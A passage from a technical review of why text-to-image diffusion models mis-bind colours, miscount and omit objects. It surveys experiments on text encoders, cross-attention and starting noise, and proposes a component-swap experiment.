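
Most pairs improved greatly as the model saw more combinations, although single runs varied a lot (for counts at 25%, the standard deviation was 42 points). The exception was shape with count, where the model mostly drew objects that touched and merged. *NumBench* proposes this kind of collision as a cause of miscounts.

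Sethi and colleagues found that training on more combinations raised accuracy even when the total number of pictures stayed fixed, leaving fewer pictures of each combination. For shapes and colours, accuracy on unseen pairs was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, 59% to 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. But each picture contains only one object in one colour, so unlike MOSAIC's spheres and cubes, these pictures don't test whether the model puts each colour on the right object.

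### Changing the loss instead of the data

*ORCA* blames the ordinary loss for the poor match between text embeddings and visual features, so it adds a second loss during training. That isn't an inference-time repair, but it is a useful experiment on the cause. For a training picture x and its caption, the program computes

Δ = W·(T5 embedding) − (CLIP embedding)

target = P·(E(x) − average of E)

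prediction = K(Δ)ᵀ·h

extra loss = ‖target − prediction‖²

The learned matrix W converts T5's embedding of the caption into CLIP's format, so Δ represents roughly what T5 encodes and CLIP doesn't. E is DINOv2, a vision network trained on pictures without captions, and P keeps the 64 directions in which DINOv2's features vary most. The vector h is the denoiser's internal state for an image region. A small network turns Δ into K, a set of 64 perpendicular directions, so the caption determines which part of h has to match the picture's features. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the extra one, and generation uses none of the added parts.

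The table shows GenEval scores, in percent, for models with 458 million parameters after 150,000 training steps. REPA is an earlier method that also matches the denoiser's states to DINOv2's features but doesn't use the caption to choose which features to match.

| GenEval category | Ordinary training | REPA | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 51.6 | 63.8 | 63.4 |
| Colour of one object | 43.1 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
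| Two objects | 3.8 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Counting | 11.6 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Position | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Colours on two objects | 2.3 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Overall | 19.1 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

All three models have the same architecture, text encoders and training pictures, so the network could learn something that the ordinary loss had not taught it. REPA accounts for most of the overall gain but hardly helps with two objects or their colours, where the caption-dependent loss adds more. The absolute scores remain very low. The share of pictures with correct colours on two objects rose from about one in 43 to one in 15.

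The counting results fit the argument less well. The model trained with the extra loss scored 19.4% on counting after 200,000 steps, while the model trained with only the ordinary loss scored 21.9% after 400,000. Longer ordinary training therefore improved counting at least as much as the extra loss did. Each configuration was also trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

Replacing Δ with T5's embedding alone, CLIP's alone or a random vector made the pictures less realistic, by a standard measure that compares generated pictures with real ones as a group. But *ORCA* doesn't report how these replacements affected binding, so the test doesn't show that the gains came from T5's extra information. The extra loss also adds both a new objective and knowledge from additional data, because DINOv2 learned from far more pictures than the image models did.

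*Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) also attributes the problem to the training objective. It reports that diffusion models trained on limited data learn false dependencies between attributes. In its example of blond hair and gender, the models ignored the requested gender or blended the attributes wrongly. Because the paper makes this claim about limited data, the example doesn't separate the objective's effect from that of the data either.

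### Would an architectural fault look the same?

Some of these results rule out the explanation that the network can't represent such scenes, because more data wouldn't have helped if it couldn't. The same U-Net that failed to count when trained on 50,000 pictures succeeded with 100,000, and Sethi and colleagues' transformer, trained on three quarters of the pairings of colour and shape, drew all the unseen ones correctly.

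The decline in accuracy as combinations are withheld from training is harder to interpret, because the architecture could also contribute to it. If attention keeps two objects apart only after training on nearly every pair, accuracy would fall in the same way, and a network that represented each object separately from the start might not fail at all. The decline in both the U-Net and the transformer doesn't rule this out, because both rely on attention and may share a weakness.

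Sethi and colleagues show that a model's design can matter a lot even when the training data stay the same. They trained models on images of two to seven circles, then asked for zero, one, eight or nine. Their transformer was right 52.5% of the time, and a U-Net of the same size 79.6%. For rotations outside the training range, however, the transformer scored 68.0% and the U-Net 11.2%. Changing only how the requested size entered the network cut accuracy on unseen sizes from 51.5% to 7.1%. The counting comparison is uncertain because the transformer's three runs differed widely, and all these tests use values outside the training range rather than new combinations. Still, the results make it unlikely that data alone determine what a model generalises.

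Jeong and colleagues reach a similar position. Although they varied the data, they conclude that current diffusion models lack mechanisms for composing several objects, and they call for stronger built-in assumptions as well as better data. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chang et al., 2024) also studies the data and allows that a better architecture could complement better data. How many examples a model needs depends on its design, so the data and architecture explanations overlap more than they compete.

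### From coloured spheres to large models

The closest link to a large model comes from Jeong and colleagues, who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 1,500 captioned pictures from SPEC, a benchmark of counts and spatial relations with realistic objects and backgrounds. They trained small added matrices and left the original weights fixed. The training loss fell for both counts and spatial relations. Accuracy rose for spatial relations but fell for counts, even on the training prompts, and other settings gave the same pattern.

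A large model can therefore also reduce its loss while its counting gets worse. The experiment is weaker evidence about why Stable Diffusion 3 miscounts to begin with, because the model was originally trained on far more pictures, and in MOSAIC the decline disappeared with enough training pictures.

Small scenes could make generalisation look harder than it is for a large model. The labels in MOSAIC's main experiments don't reflect similarities between colours, such as purple being closer to red than to green, whereas text embeddings do. When Jeong and colleagues gave their transformer CLIP embeddings instead, accuracy on unseen combinations improved noticeably, though it still fell as they withheld more combinations. A separately trained encoder without text did about as well, so the gain may not come from language. Small scenes could also make the problem look easier, since real pictures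 vary in far more ways. Sethi and colleagues tested eight pretrained text-to-image models on simple counting prompts, and the best reached 58%.

*How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) trains models only on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly centre on one object. It reports competitive GenEval scores for generating two objects and for giving two objects the right colours, which suggests that a model may not need to see objects combined in order to combine them. However, the photographs can include other things in the background, which may provide more combinations than the labels suggest.

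Large pretrained models have also learned many of the combinations they get wrong. Stable Diffusion often draws all the objects in a four-object prompt when run with another seed, optimised embeddings roughly doubled version 1.4's colour score, and FLUX.1 [schnell] drew white stop signs once researchers weakened its learned association with red. "Never taught" is too strong for these cases. A defender of the view can say that training left the skill unreliable, but that weaker claim does not rule out a fault in the encoder, in attention or in the noise.

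## Is the right information still in the encoded prompt when the picture is wrong?

The denoiser receives the prompt only as embeddings. If "a red car and a green bench" and "a green car and a red bench" had identical embeddings, no change to the denoiser alone could make it reliably put the colours on the right objects. A program would have to supply the colour-object pairs again from the prompt, as SynGen does with its parser. If the embeddings differ, the denoiser could in principle tell the prompts apart, and a wrong picture means it failed to use the difference. *ORCA* takes a position in between, arguing that the encoder preserves the pairs but in a form poorly aligned with visual features.

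Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, built a model whose encoded prompt lacked the information needed to match colours to shapes. They trained small diffusion transformers from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in a stated arrangement, such as "red square is above blue circle". One version received a fixed random vector for each word and nothing about word order, so swapping the two colours in a prompt left its input unchanged. It drew the right shapes in 86% of pictures and the right colours in 90%, but matched the colours to the shapes in only 42%. When Wang and colleagues added a code for each word's position, the model matched them correctly in 86%.

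Even 42% is high for a model that can't tell which colour belongs to which object. With two objects and two colours, guessing gives the right pairing half the time, so a correct picture doesn't show that the embeddings contained the right pairs. This limits the argument that Stable Diffusion's embeddings must contain enough information if another seed gives a correct picture. The argument works well for objects, because a model hardly ever draws a frog by accident. It works less well for colours and counts, since a model with only "several apples" to work from will sometimes draw five.

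### What a probe can read

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear probes on the single embedding that CLIP makes for a whole caption. Each caption described two objects, and each probe predicted one object's attribute from four or eight options. The probes were 99% to 100% accurate on test captions containing only object-attribute pairs absent from training. Yet when CLIP matched pictures to captions, it picked the real caption over a version with the attributes swapped only 50% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

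The image embeddings also contained the pairs, which probes identified with 95% to 99% accuracy. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that CLIP's text and image encoders both store the binding, but in forms that aren't aligned with each other. A linear transformation of the text embeddings improved the matching between text and images. An embedding can therefore contain information that a probe reads easily but another process, here the comparison with an image, barely uses.

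A good probe score can be weak evidence that an encoder has learned to pair attributes with objects. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained another text encoder to register which attributes a caption contains, but not which objects have them. A probe still recovered the pairs 85% of the time. A caption's words and their order determine the pairs, so many encodings probably retain enough information for a probe to recover them. These probes also use one embedding per caption, whereas Stable Diffusion's denoiser uses 77 token embeddings. Magnet found problems with colour in the separate token embeddings, as did Zarei and colleagues.

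A signal in the embeddings can also predict a failure without showing that information is missing. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, tried to reconstruct the embedding of a full prompt, such as "a studio photo of a blue pizza", from the embeddings of its parts. They measured the relative error

R = ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the embedding of the full prompt and ĥ is the reconstruction, and combined it with other measures into an index. When they compared a picture with a wrong attribute and one with a right attribute, the index was higher for the wrong one 89% of the time. But their prompts contrast common combinations with rare ones, so a high index may simply mark unusual requests, which the denoiser may draw badly for its own reasons.

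Wu and Summa then trained small adapters to reduce the reconstruction error. The error fell, but colours got worse on the six prompts in this comparison. An edit to the denoiser's attention raised the share of correctly coloured pixels on the object by 2.7 percentage points. Six prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the idea that repairing a visible defect in the embeddings may not fix the image.

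### What single tokens make the denoiser draw

A stricter test uses the denoiser to check what a token's embeddings contain. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encode the full prompt, keep the embeddings of one token, and replace all the others with embeddings from a prompt made only of padding. The denoiser generates a picture from this sequence, and a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, judges whether the picture shows the word or expression that the token came from. In a check on 50 such cases, Qwen2-VL's judgments matched people's 93% of the time.

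The main tests used FLUX.1 [schnell], whose main text encoder is T5, and 3,891 nouns, names and adjectives from 1,053 benchmark prompts. For 89% of these items, at least one token was enough to make the item appear. The meaning was usually in one or two tokens. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was enough for the whole expression.

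In items with several tokens, 52% of the tokens couldn't produce the item. Replacing these tokens with padding raised the share of pictures that matched the prompt from 83.5% to 87.0%. The gain was only 12 prompts out of 339, but it suggests that these tokens sometimes do harm.

The same test gave a very different result on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that uses CLIP, where 55% of items had no token that could produce them. CLIP may still have encoded those items, because the test replaced the end-of-text embedding along with the others. That embedding alone gave a matching picture for 62% of prompts, compared with 73% for the full prompt. CLIP evidently gathers much of the content at the end of the sequence, as Magnet's experiments with colour also suggested.

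### How often one word's embedding contains another

Kaplan and colleagues used the same method to look for leakage. They made one picture from an item as encoded in the full prompt and another from the item encoded by itself. If a second item from the prompt appeared only in the first picture, they counted a leak. They found leaks in 10.7% of 15,950 pairs of items. Leaks from earlier words to later ones were about as common as leaks in the other direction, as one would expect from an encoder without a causal mask.

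Some of this flow is useful, as when information from "old" reaches "man". After Kaplan and colleagues excluded items that belong together, 6.5% remained. In Sana, whose Gemma encoder does have a causal mask, 17% of pairs showed some flow. All these rates are approximate, because people agreed with the judge in only 81% of the leakage cases they checked.

The low rates are encouraging for objects but don't explain binding. In "a green dog", the embedding of "dog" produced no green, so the denoiser apparently has to combine "green" with "dog" itself. It may rely on traces in the two embeddings that have no visible effect when a token is used alone. Either way, when a prompt contains two coloured objects, the denoiser could match a colour to the wrong object even if every word is well encoded.

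Leakage does cause errors with ambiguous words. For "bats fly around a baseball stadium", FLUX.1 draws baseball bats. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 such prompts, each with a clear intended meaning that the picture contradicted. In 93% of them, the word's embedding from the full prompt already produced the wrong meaning, while its embedding from a short phrase such as "bats fly" produced the right one.

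Inserting the embedding from the short phrase cut the error rate from 94% to 14% on FLUX.1 [schnell] and from 79% to 20% on FLUX.1-dev. A method that acts on the denoiser by giving each item its own box reduced it only to 43% and 39%. In these cases the text encoder caused the errors, because the word's embedding lacked the right meaning. But the researchers chose the prompts because they fail, so the 93% doesn't show how often the encoder causes errors in ordinary use.

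### Items that no token could produce

For the other 11% of items, no single token worked. In 88% of those cases, even a picture made from all of the item's tokens didn't show it. T5 may have encoded the item poorly, or the denoiser may never have learned what it looks like. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the item's embeddings into a request to describe it and had T5's decoder write the description. The decoder is the text-generating part of T5, which FLUX.1 doesn't use. GPT-4o then judged the descriptions.

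The description was accurate for 67% of the neglected items. For example, T5 described a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece from the embeddings of "tuba", although FLUX.1 couldn't draw one. For the other 33%, such as "pawn", the description was incomplete or wrong, which suggests weak encoding. Together, the figures imply that T5 encoded roughly 3% of all the items weakly, and that another 6% or 7% were well encoded but never drawn.

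The 67% covers only items that FLUX.1 couldn't draw even without competition from the rest of the prompt. It excludes cases such as a bench that goes missing only when the prompt also names a car. For common objects like that, the 89% is more relevant, because it shows that an embedding taken from a full prompt can usually produce its object once the other words are removed. Also, T5's decoder was trained together with its encoder, so it may be able to decode embeddings that no denoiser could use.

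### Reading a relation from its own word or from a neighbour

Wang and colleagues also traced how their small models use the prompt. The models had to place two shapes in one of eight spatial relations, so the results are only indirect evidence about colours and counts. They show that information from the same prompt can reach the picture by different routes, depending on the encoder.

In the model with random vectors and position codes, "above" has its own vector, which contains no information about the shapes. The researchers found two cross-attention heads that use the relation and shape words separately. From the first denoising step, one head attends to the relation word and produces a gradient across the canvas that marks where the first object should go. For "above", the gradient is strongest at the top. Later, in the marked area, the other head attends to the shape word and helps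 form the object. Blocking the first head's attention to the relation word cut the share of correct relations from 67% to 33%, and blocking the second head's attention to the object cut the share of correct shapes from 90% to 76%.

In the model with T5, hiding the relation word from the denoiser made little difference, but hiding the second shape word ("circle") lowered the accuracy of shapes, binding and relations by 50%. T5 had already mixed the relation into the embedding of "circle", and the denoiser read both the shape and the relation from that embedding. To confirm this, Wang and colleagues subtracted the average contribution of "lower left" from the embedding of the second shape and added three times the average contribution of another relation. The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours, so the information was readable from the embedding and the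 denoiser used it.

Adding one filler word to the prompt then broke the spatial relation in the pictures. The training captions had the form "red square is above blue circle". The table shows the effect of changing "blue circle" to "the blue circle" in the prompt, as percentages of correct pictures.

| Text encoder | Binding, as trained | Binding, with "the" | Relation, as trained | Relation, with "the" |
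|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with positions | 85.5 | 87.7 | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| T5 | 82.0 | 89.4 | 80.8 | 49.8 |
| CLIP | 77.2 | 80.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 |

With T5, adding "the" shifts the embedding of "circle" in a direction that the denoiser treats as a change of relation. Across test prompts covering all eight relations, the first object was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second, in pictures 128 pixels wide. T5 surely still distinguishes "above" from "below" when "the" is present, but the denoiser had learned to infer the relation from one direction in the embedding, and that direction no longer indicated the correct relation.

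A fused embedding isn't always fragile. The CLIP version also got the relation mainly from the second shape word, yet adding "the" didn't hurt its performance. No version lost accuracy on binding either. A denoiser can depend on a narrow feature of an embedding and fail when the wording changes, and this may also apply to attributes. The binding scores are weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues describe a training set in which the first object is always red and the second always blue, so a model could infer the colours from word order.

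Large models also learn from far more varied captions. When Wang and colleagues examined PixArt-Σ, an existing model with a T5 encoder, only eight of 30 object pairs gave usable results. For the prompt they studied most closely, which described a dog to the left of a human, most of the spatial information was in the relation word and some was in the nouns.

Even with T5, a small model may use the relation word directly. In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, Li and Wang studied a six-layer transformer with 36 cross-attention heads and found two early heads that turn relation words into directional patterns. Removing one of them cut spatial accuracy from 84% to 35%, and removing both lowered it by 64 points. The embeddings stayed the same, so a wrong picture alone doesn't show that the encoder lost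 anything.

Li and Wang also found heads in a later layer that help bind colours and shapes. Removing these alone had almost no effect, but removing them along with the first layer's heads did much more damage than the separate effects would predict. Researchers who remove one head at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use certain information.

### Rewriting the prompt or steering attention

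*CCG Diffusion* changes both the encoder's input text and the denoiser's attention in pretrained models, so the effects of the two can be compared. For "a blue banana and a green vase", it puts two sentences before the prompt, one placing a blue banana on the left and one placing a green vase on the right. It also uses a loss to pull each phrase's attention to its side, and strengthens the attention guidance when the prompt contains attributes. The table shows how much the automatic T2I-CompBench++ scores fall when one part is removed.

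| Removed part | Model | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement sentences | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| Placement sentences | Sana | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Stronger guidance | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Stronger guidance | Sana | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Left and right loss | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Left and right loss | Sana | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

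Added sentences help more on Sana, while attention guidance helps more on Stable Diffusion. This difference is clearest for colour. For texture, stronger guidance matters more than the sentences even on Sana. The placement sentences restate which colour belongs to which object, but they also suggest a layout that the original prompt doesn't contain.

A second experiment isolates word order better because its prompts use nearly the same words. "The boy looks at the girl with a telescope" is ambiguous about who has the telescope. *CCG Diffusion* rewrites it as either "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at" or "With a telescope, the boy looks at the girl". Without this rewriting, the share of pictures showing the intended meaning fell by 18.0 points on Sana and by 4.1 points on Stable Diffusion, though the drop on Stable Diffusion was not statistically significant.

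This fits the paper's explanation that Gemma is the better encoder, but Sana's newer denoiser may instead be better at using structure that both encoders preserve. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training the same denoiser design with each encoder, as Wang and colleagues did on a small scale.

### Attributes, objects and numbers

Information about objects is usually still in the encoded prompt, as the single-token pictures and the missing objects that Baek and colleagues restored suggest. Weak encoding explains the failures with some rare words, and leakage explains those with some ambiguous words. When the encoder is CLIP, it probably contributes more to the errors, judging by Hong and colleagues' rotation test.

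For attributes, the answer depends on the encoder and is less certain. CLIP's embedding of a whole caption contains the right pairs, but the token embedding for one object can contain another object's colour, and nobody has shown that Stable Diffusion's denoiser can recover the right pairs in that case. In models that use T5 or a language model, the encoding seems to preserve the colour word, as the white stop signs from FLUX.1 [schnell] suggest, but that prompt has only one object. None of these experiments tests whether the token embeddings still contain the right pairs for prompts where a large model swapped two colours in the picture.

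There is too little evidence to say firmly whether the encoded prompt still holds the right number when the picture is wrong. Kaplan and colleagues left out number words, and every picture in Wang and colleagues' experiments had two objects. "Three" and "five" are different tokens, so the encoder is very unlikely to lose the difference entirely. It is less clear whether the denoiser gets a value precise enough to count with, because the number features in FLUX.1 [schnell] overlap so much.

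Supplying the number in another way doesn't help much either. *CCG Diffusion* uses a loss that takes the number from the prompt, picks that many separate places in the noun's attention map, and pulls attention toward them. Removing this loss lowered the counting score by only 0.013 on Stable Diffusion and by an insignificant 0.005 on Sana. So even if the encoded prompt contained a clear "five", a denoiser that can't keep five objects apart would still miscount.

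## What a successful repair shows about the cause

When Attend-and-Excite strengthens the attention to a neglected frog and the frog appears, it is tempting to conclude that weak attention caused the omission. The same reasoning can support the views that blame embeddings, internal features or starting noise. For any part X of the process, the argument goes as follows:

1. Strengthening X removes the failure.
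2. If strengthening X removes a failure, weak X caused it.
3. Therefore, weak X caused the failure.

Experiments can establish step 1, but step 2 is false, because a stronger X can make up for a fault somewhere else. Suppose a bench appears whenever three numbers add up to more than 1.0. They stand for how clearly the embeddings encode the bench, how much attention it gets, and how much room the starting noise leaves for it. (This model and its numbers are invented.)

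| Run | Embeddings | Attention | Room | Sum | Bench appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Failure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| Failure, attention raised | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Failure, embeddings strengthened | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Yes |

The failed run differs from the successful one only in its noise, yet either raising the attention or strengthening the embeddings restores the missing bench. Two research groups could each test one of these repairs, see it work, and wrongly conclude that the part of the model they adjusted had caused the failure.

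Weak attention can be called a cause of the omission, since the bench would have appeared with more of it. But so can the embeddings and the noise, since the right change to either would also have made the bench appear. This sense of "cause" therefore doesn't favour any of the views.

A successful repair often reveals more about the parts of the model it leaves unchanged than about the parts it changes. Attend-and-Excite uses the original text embeddings, so when it restores a missing frog, those embeddings must have held enough information to produce one. This inference doesn't work for SynGen or a layout planner, because they supply the missing information themselves.

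### Repairs that change several things at once

Most repairs change more than the part they target. Moving the latent to strengthen a word's attention also changes the layout, and every later computation starts from the new latent. Editing a word's embedding changes both its keys, which affect where the word influences the image, and its values, which determine what it adds there.

*Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) repairs an error that has several possible explanations. Given the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model produced a night scene with a moon in the early denoising steps. Using a prompt that named a dog and a bird for those steps, then switching to the real prompt, produced a wolf and a bat at midday. The paper attributes the error to associations that the diffusion model has learned. But the temporary prompt also kept the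 embedding of "bat" out of the early steps, and that embedding may itself encode an association with night.

The temporary prompt also changed the layout, which affected the final image. When the early layout came from a rat, which doesn't fly, the image showed a sitting wolf with bat wings.

### Three results that test the argument

When strengthening a signal repairs a picture, it can be wrong to conclude that the signal had been too weak. Omission-signal steering, the repair in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, strengthens a signal that marks an object as missing, and the missing object appears. Yet the paper's probes found that this signal was stronger in the failed pictures than in the successful ones.

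In the matched comparison by Mazur and colleagues, choosing features by co-activation corrected colours about as often as choosing them from an attribution graph (76.7% against 82.1%, not a significant difference). Correcting the colours is therefore weak evidence that either method identified the right features.

A grid planted in the starting latent can correct a miscount whatever caused it, because the grid supplies the number.

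### Causing the failure in a correct picture

A better test starts with a successful run and copies in one part of a failed run. If that part caused the failure, the object should disappear. In the invented example, this test correctly identifies the noise as the cause. Copying in the failed run's noise lowers the sum from 1.2 to 0.9, while copying in its attention or embeddings changes nothing.

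Most experiments on real models have damaged them more crudely. Mazur and colleagues removed the cat from 88.9% of pictures by suppressing the features for "cat". Bae and colleagues deleted parts of the cross-attention output, and Park and colleagues weakened attention heads.

These results show that the model needs those parts to draw the concept, but it also needs many others, and enough damage to any of them would remove the cat. Mazur and colleagues multiplied the features by −60, which is probably far outside their normal range. A more realistic test would measure how much a part differs between natural failures and successes, and change it by only that amount. For example, if peak attention to "frog" averages 0.60 in successes and 0.45 in failures, the test would lower it to 0.45 in runs that normally succeed. If the frog still usually appears, weak attention alone doesn't explain the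 omissions.

### Removing one word

Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, remove a single word from the prompt instead. They generate a picture with Stable Diffusion from the full prompt, record the cross-attention during denoising, and map where each token contributes. Then they generate again without the word, using the same seed. For each attention head, a "spike score" measures how much the distribution of the tokens' contributions has changed. They report that, on prompts that combine several things or describe relations, heads specialise and the patterns vary across the denoising steps.

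Because the seed stays the same, any difference between the two pictures comes from removing the word. The experiment can show that a word affects the picture and which heads respond most, but not whether the encoder or the attention is responsible for an error. Removing "green" from "a red car and a green bench" changes CLIP's embeddings of "bench", the end-of-text token and the padding, and moves "bench" one position earlier, so a head may be responding to any of these changes.

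A high score also doesn't show that the head's response changed the picture. To test that, researchers would have to copy the head's output from one run into the other. Removing "green" from the prompt also doesn't reproduce the failure in which the model ignores the word, because a brown bench is correct for the new prompt.

### Swapping one component and holding the rest

*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) makes a narrower change. It keeps the words of one prompt but takes the end-of-text embedding from another, starting the swap at different points in a 50-step run. It concludes from how well the images match each prompt that this embedding conveys its information in the first few steps. The experiment isolates the contribution of one embedding, though swapping it still changes both keys and values.

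New embeddings can change both what the words contribute to an image and where they act. To separate these two effects, researchers can record the attention weights in one run and replay them in another, so that the new embeddings change only what the words contribute. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) developed this kind of intervention for editing pictures.

A swap also needs a matched control, because any disturbance may turn some failures into successes. In the omission-signal study, a random shift in the heads with the most accurate probes produced over half of the gain on six-object prompts. Applying the "missing" direction to 300 randomly chosen heads produced no gain, so the choice of heads mattered as well as the direction.

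The strength of the intervention also needs to match across tests. When Mazur and colleagues turned dogs into cats, they suppressed the dog features less strongly in the combined test than in the test of those features alone. They acknowledge that the two tests therefore differ in more than the added feature.

### Switching the prompt partway through

Another way to look for a cause is to test when a change to the prompt still affects the image. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step. They repeated this for every step, with 100 seeds, about 800 descriptions and five models, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. They then used a vision-language model to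 check whether the added concept appeared in the final image.

τ measures time, falling from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture. τ₅₀ is the latest point at which a switch still adds the concept at least 50% of the time, and τ₇₀ is the equivalent for 70%. These are the averages for adding an accessory to a person.

| Model | τ₅₀ | τ₇₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
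| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

For SDXL, which used 40 steps, a τ₅₀ of 0.41 means the switch still worked half the time after about 24 steps. Accessories were among the concepts that could be added latest. Style, weather, time of day and colour had to be added much earlier, with age and gender in between. Unusual combinations also needed an earlier switch. For example, a horse in a living room had to be added earlier than a cat.

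Removing a concept by switching back to the plain prompt stopped working considerably earlier than adding one did. The cut-off therefore depends on both the concept and what the picture already contains. Experiments that try to cause an omission may need to intervene earlier than those that try to repair one.

The design gives good evidence about when the prompt can still change a picture, because the images in each comparison start from the same noise and follow the same path up to the switch. The results were similar with four judging models and with reworded prompts, although these checks covered only a few categories on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Sammani and colleagues discarded seeds that produced the concept even when the prompt did not mention it, such as those that put a mountain in the picture when the prompt said only "landscape". This was necessary for a fair test, but it excludes the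 noise most favourable to the concept and may make the cut-offs look earlier than they would be for all seeds.

The experiment can't identify the faulty component, because switching the prompt changes the embeddings, the attention and everything that follows from them. A late switch could fail because the denoiser makes little use of the text by then or because the layout is already fixed in the latent. In SDXL, attention maps tended to be clearer when the switch came early enough to work, but this is a visual impression from examples and doesn't show that the clearer maps caused the success. The colour test covered only a single table, and counting wasn't tested, so the study doesn't show when colours are assigned to two objects or when the number of objects is fixed.

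### Why early repairs don't favour any view

Many repairs work only in the early steps, and researchers sometimes cite this as evidence for their own explanation. But every view predicts it:

- Better embeddings must act while the text still has a strong influence.
- Attention must give each object a region before the layout is fixed.
- Internal features must counter a learned association before it reaches the image.
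- The layout that develops from the starting noise becomes harder to change as the picture forms.
- A model that never learned a combination properly still fixes its layout early, so later help comes too late.

The same point follows from the rule for updating beliefs. For two views A and B,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result given A) / P(result given B)

If both views make it 95% likely that only early repairs work, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

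The prompt affects the picture most early in denoising. *eDiff-I* (2022) reported that switching the prompt in the last 7% of denoising left the picture unchanged, while switching it in the first 40% changed the picture completely.

The timing of a repair may still help distinguish kinds of failure. In *Semantic Guidance Tuning for Text-To-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), one prompt was for a brown bird and a blue bear. When extra guidance began after a delay, the bird changed from blue to brown, but the bear was still missing. In that image, at least, the colour could still be corrected when it was too late to add the missing object. This doesn't show whether the encoder, the attention or the noise caused the bear to go missing.

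### A proposed experiment with three swaps

Researchers could compare the views directly by repairing the same failed pictures in several ways. The design proposed below, which is not a published experiment, uses SDXL because that model's separate cross-attention layers make the attention weights easy to record and replay.

For each failed picture, the program would take the embeddings, the cross-attention weights and the starting noise each from either the failed run or a donor, giving eight combinations. The combination with no donor parts should reproduce the failed picture exactly, which checks that the replay works. The views predict different results for the other seven.

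| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The text encoder mixes the objects | Donor embeddings repair most failures, even with the failed run's attention weights and noise |
| Words compete for regions | Donor attention weights repair most failures, even with the old embeddings and noise |
| The starting noise leaves too little room | Donor noise repairs most failures, but donor attention weights repair few while the old noise remains |
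| Internal features override the prompt | Many failures survive all three swaps but disappear when researchers suppress the competing feature |
| Training didn't teach the combination | Failures survive all three swaps for rare combinations much more often than for common ones |

Replaying the old attention weights would block any effect that embeddings and noise may have through attention. The researchers should therefore repeat the embedding and noise swaps while letting the denoiser compute new weights. If donor noise helps only in the repeat, its effect passes through attention, and the noise and competition views describe two stages of the same failure.

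The failures may also have more than one cause. Suppose donor embeddings repair 10% of the pictures, donor attention repairs 15%, and both together repair 70%. Separate effects would add up to about 25%, so the extra 45 points would mean that many failures need both repairs. If each swap repaired 70% alone and both together repaired 75%, either part could compensate for the other, as in the invented bench example. Researchers would then need the reverse test, which puts parts of failed runs into successful ones.

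The choice of donors could decide the outcome in advance, because noise chosen for having produced a correct picture from the same prompt would probably repair the failure on its own. Donor noise should therefore come from seeds that worked on other prompts, and donor embeddings, perhaps from a reworded prompt, should have worked with other seeds. Donor attention weights also carry a layout, so as a control the program could give "car" and "bench" the average of their two donor maps, which keeps the layout but gives neither word its own region. If the averaged maps repair as many pictures as the separate maps, the layout accounts for the repairs.

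Some failures would disappear after any change. If a model usually draws both objects in a two-object prompt, new noise would fix many failed pictures whatever had caused the failure. Swapping in parts from other failed runs would show how much of each gain comes from making any change at all. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two combinations, such as 40% and 50%, would require roughly 400 failed pictures, or 3,200 images for all eight combinations, not counting the controls. The experiment is feasible, since the search for reliable seeds took about nine times as many images.

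Dropped objects, wrong colours and miscounts may have different causes, so each needs its own version of the experiment. Counting needs a further check, because attention weights from a correct picture of five suitcases may already mark five places, much as a planted grid does. The researchers could replay weights from a picture of four suitcases while the prompt asks for five. If the model draws four, the count came from the weights.

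The design would need another factor for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoisers keep changing the text vectors. Researchers could swap those vectors partway through while keeping the original input embeddings. If this repaired pictures that new input embeddings didn't, the fault would probably lie in how the denoiser processes the text.
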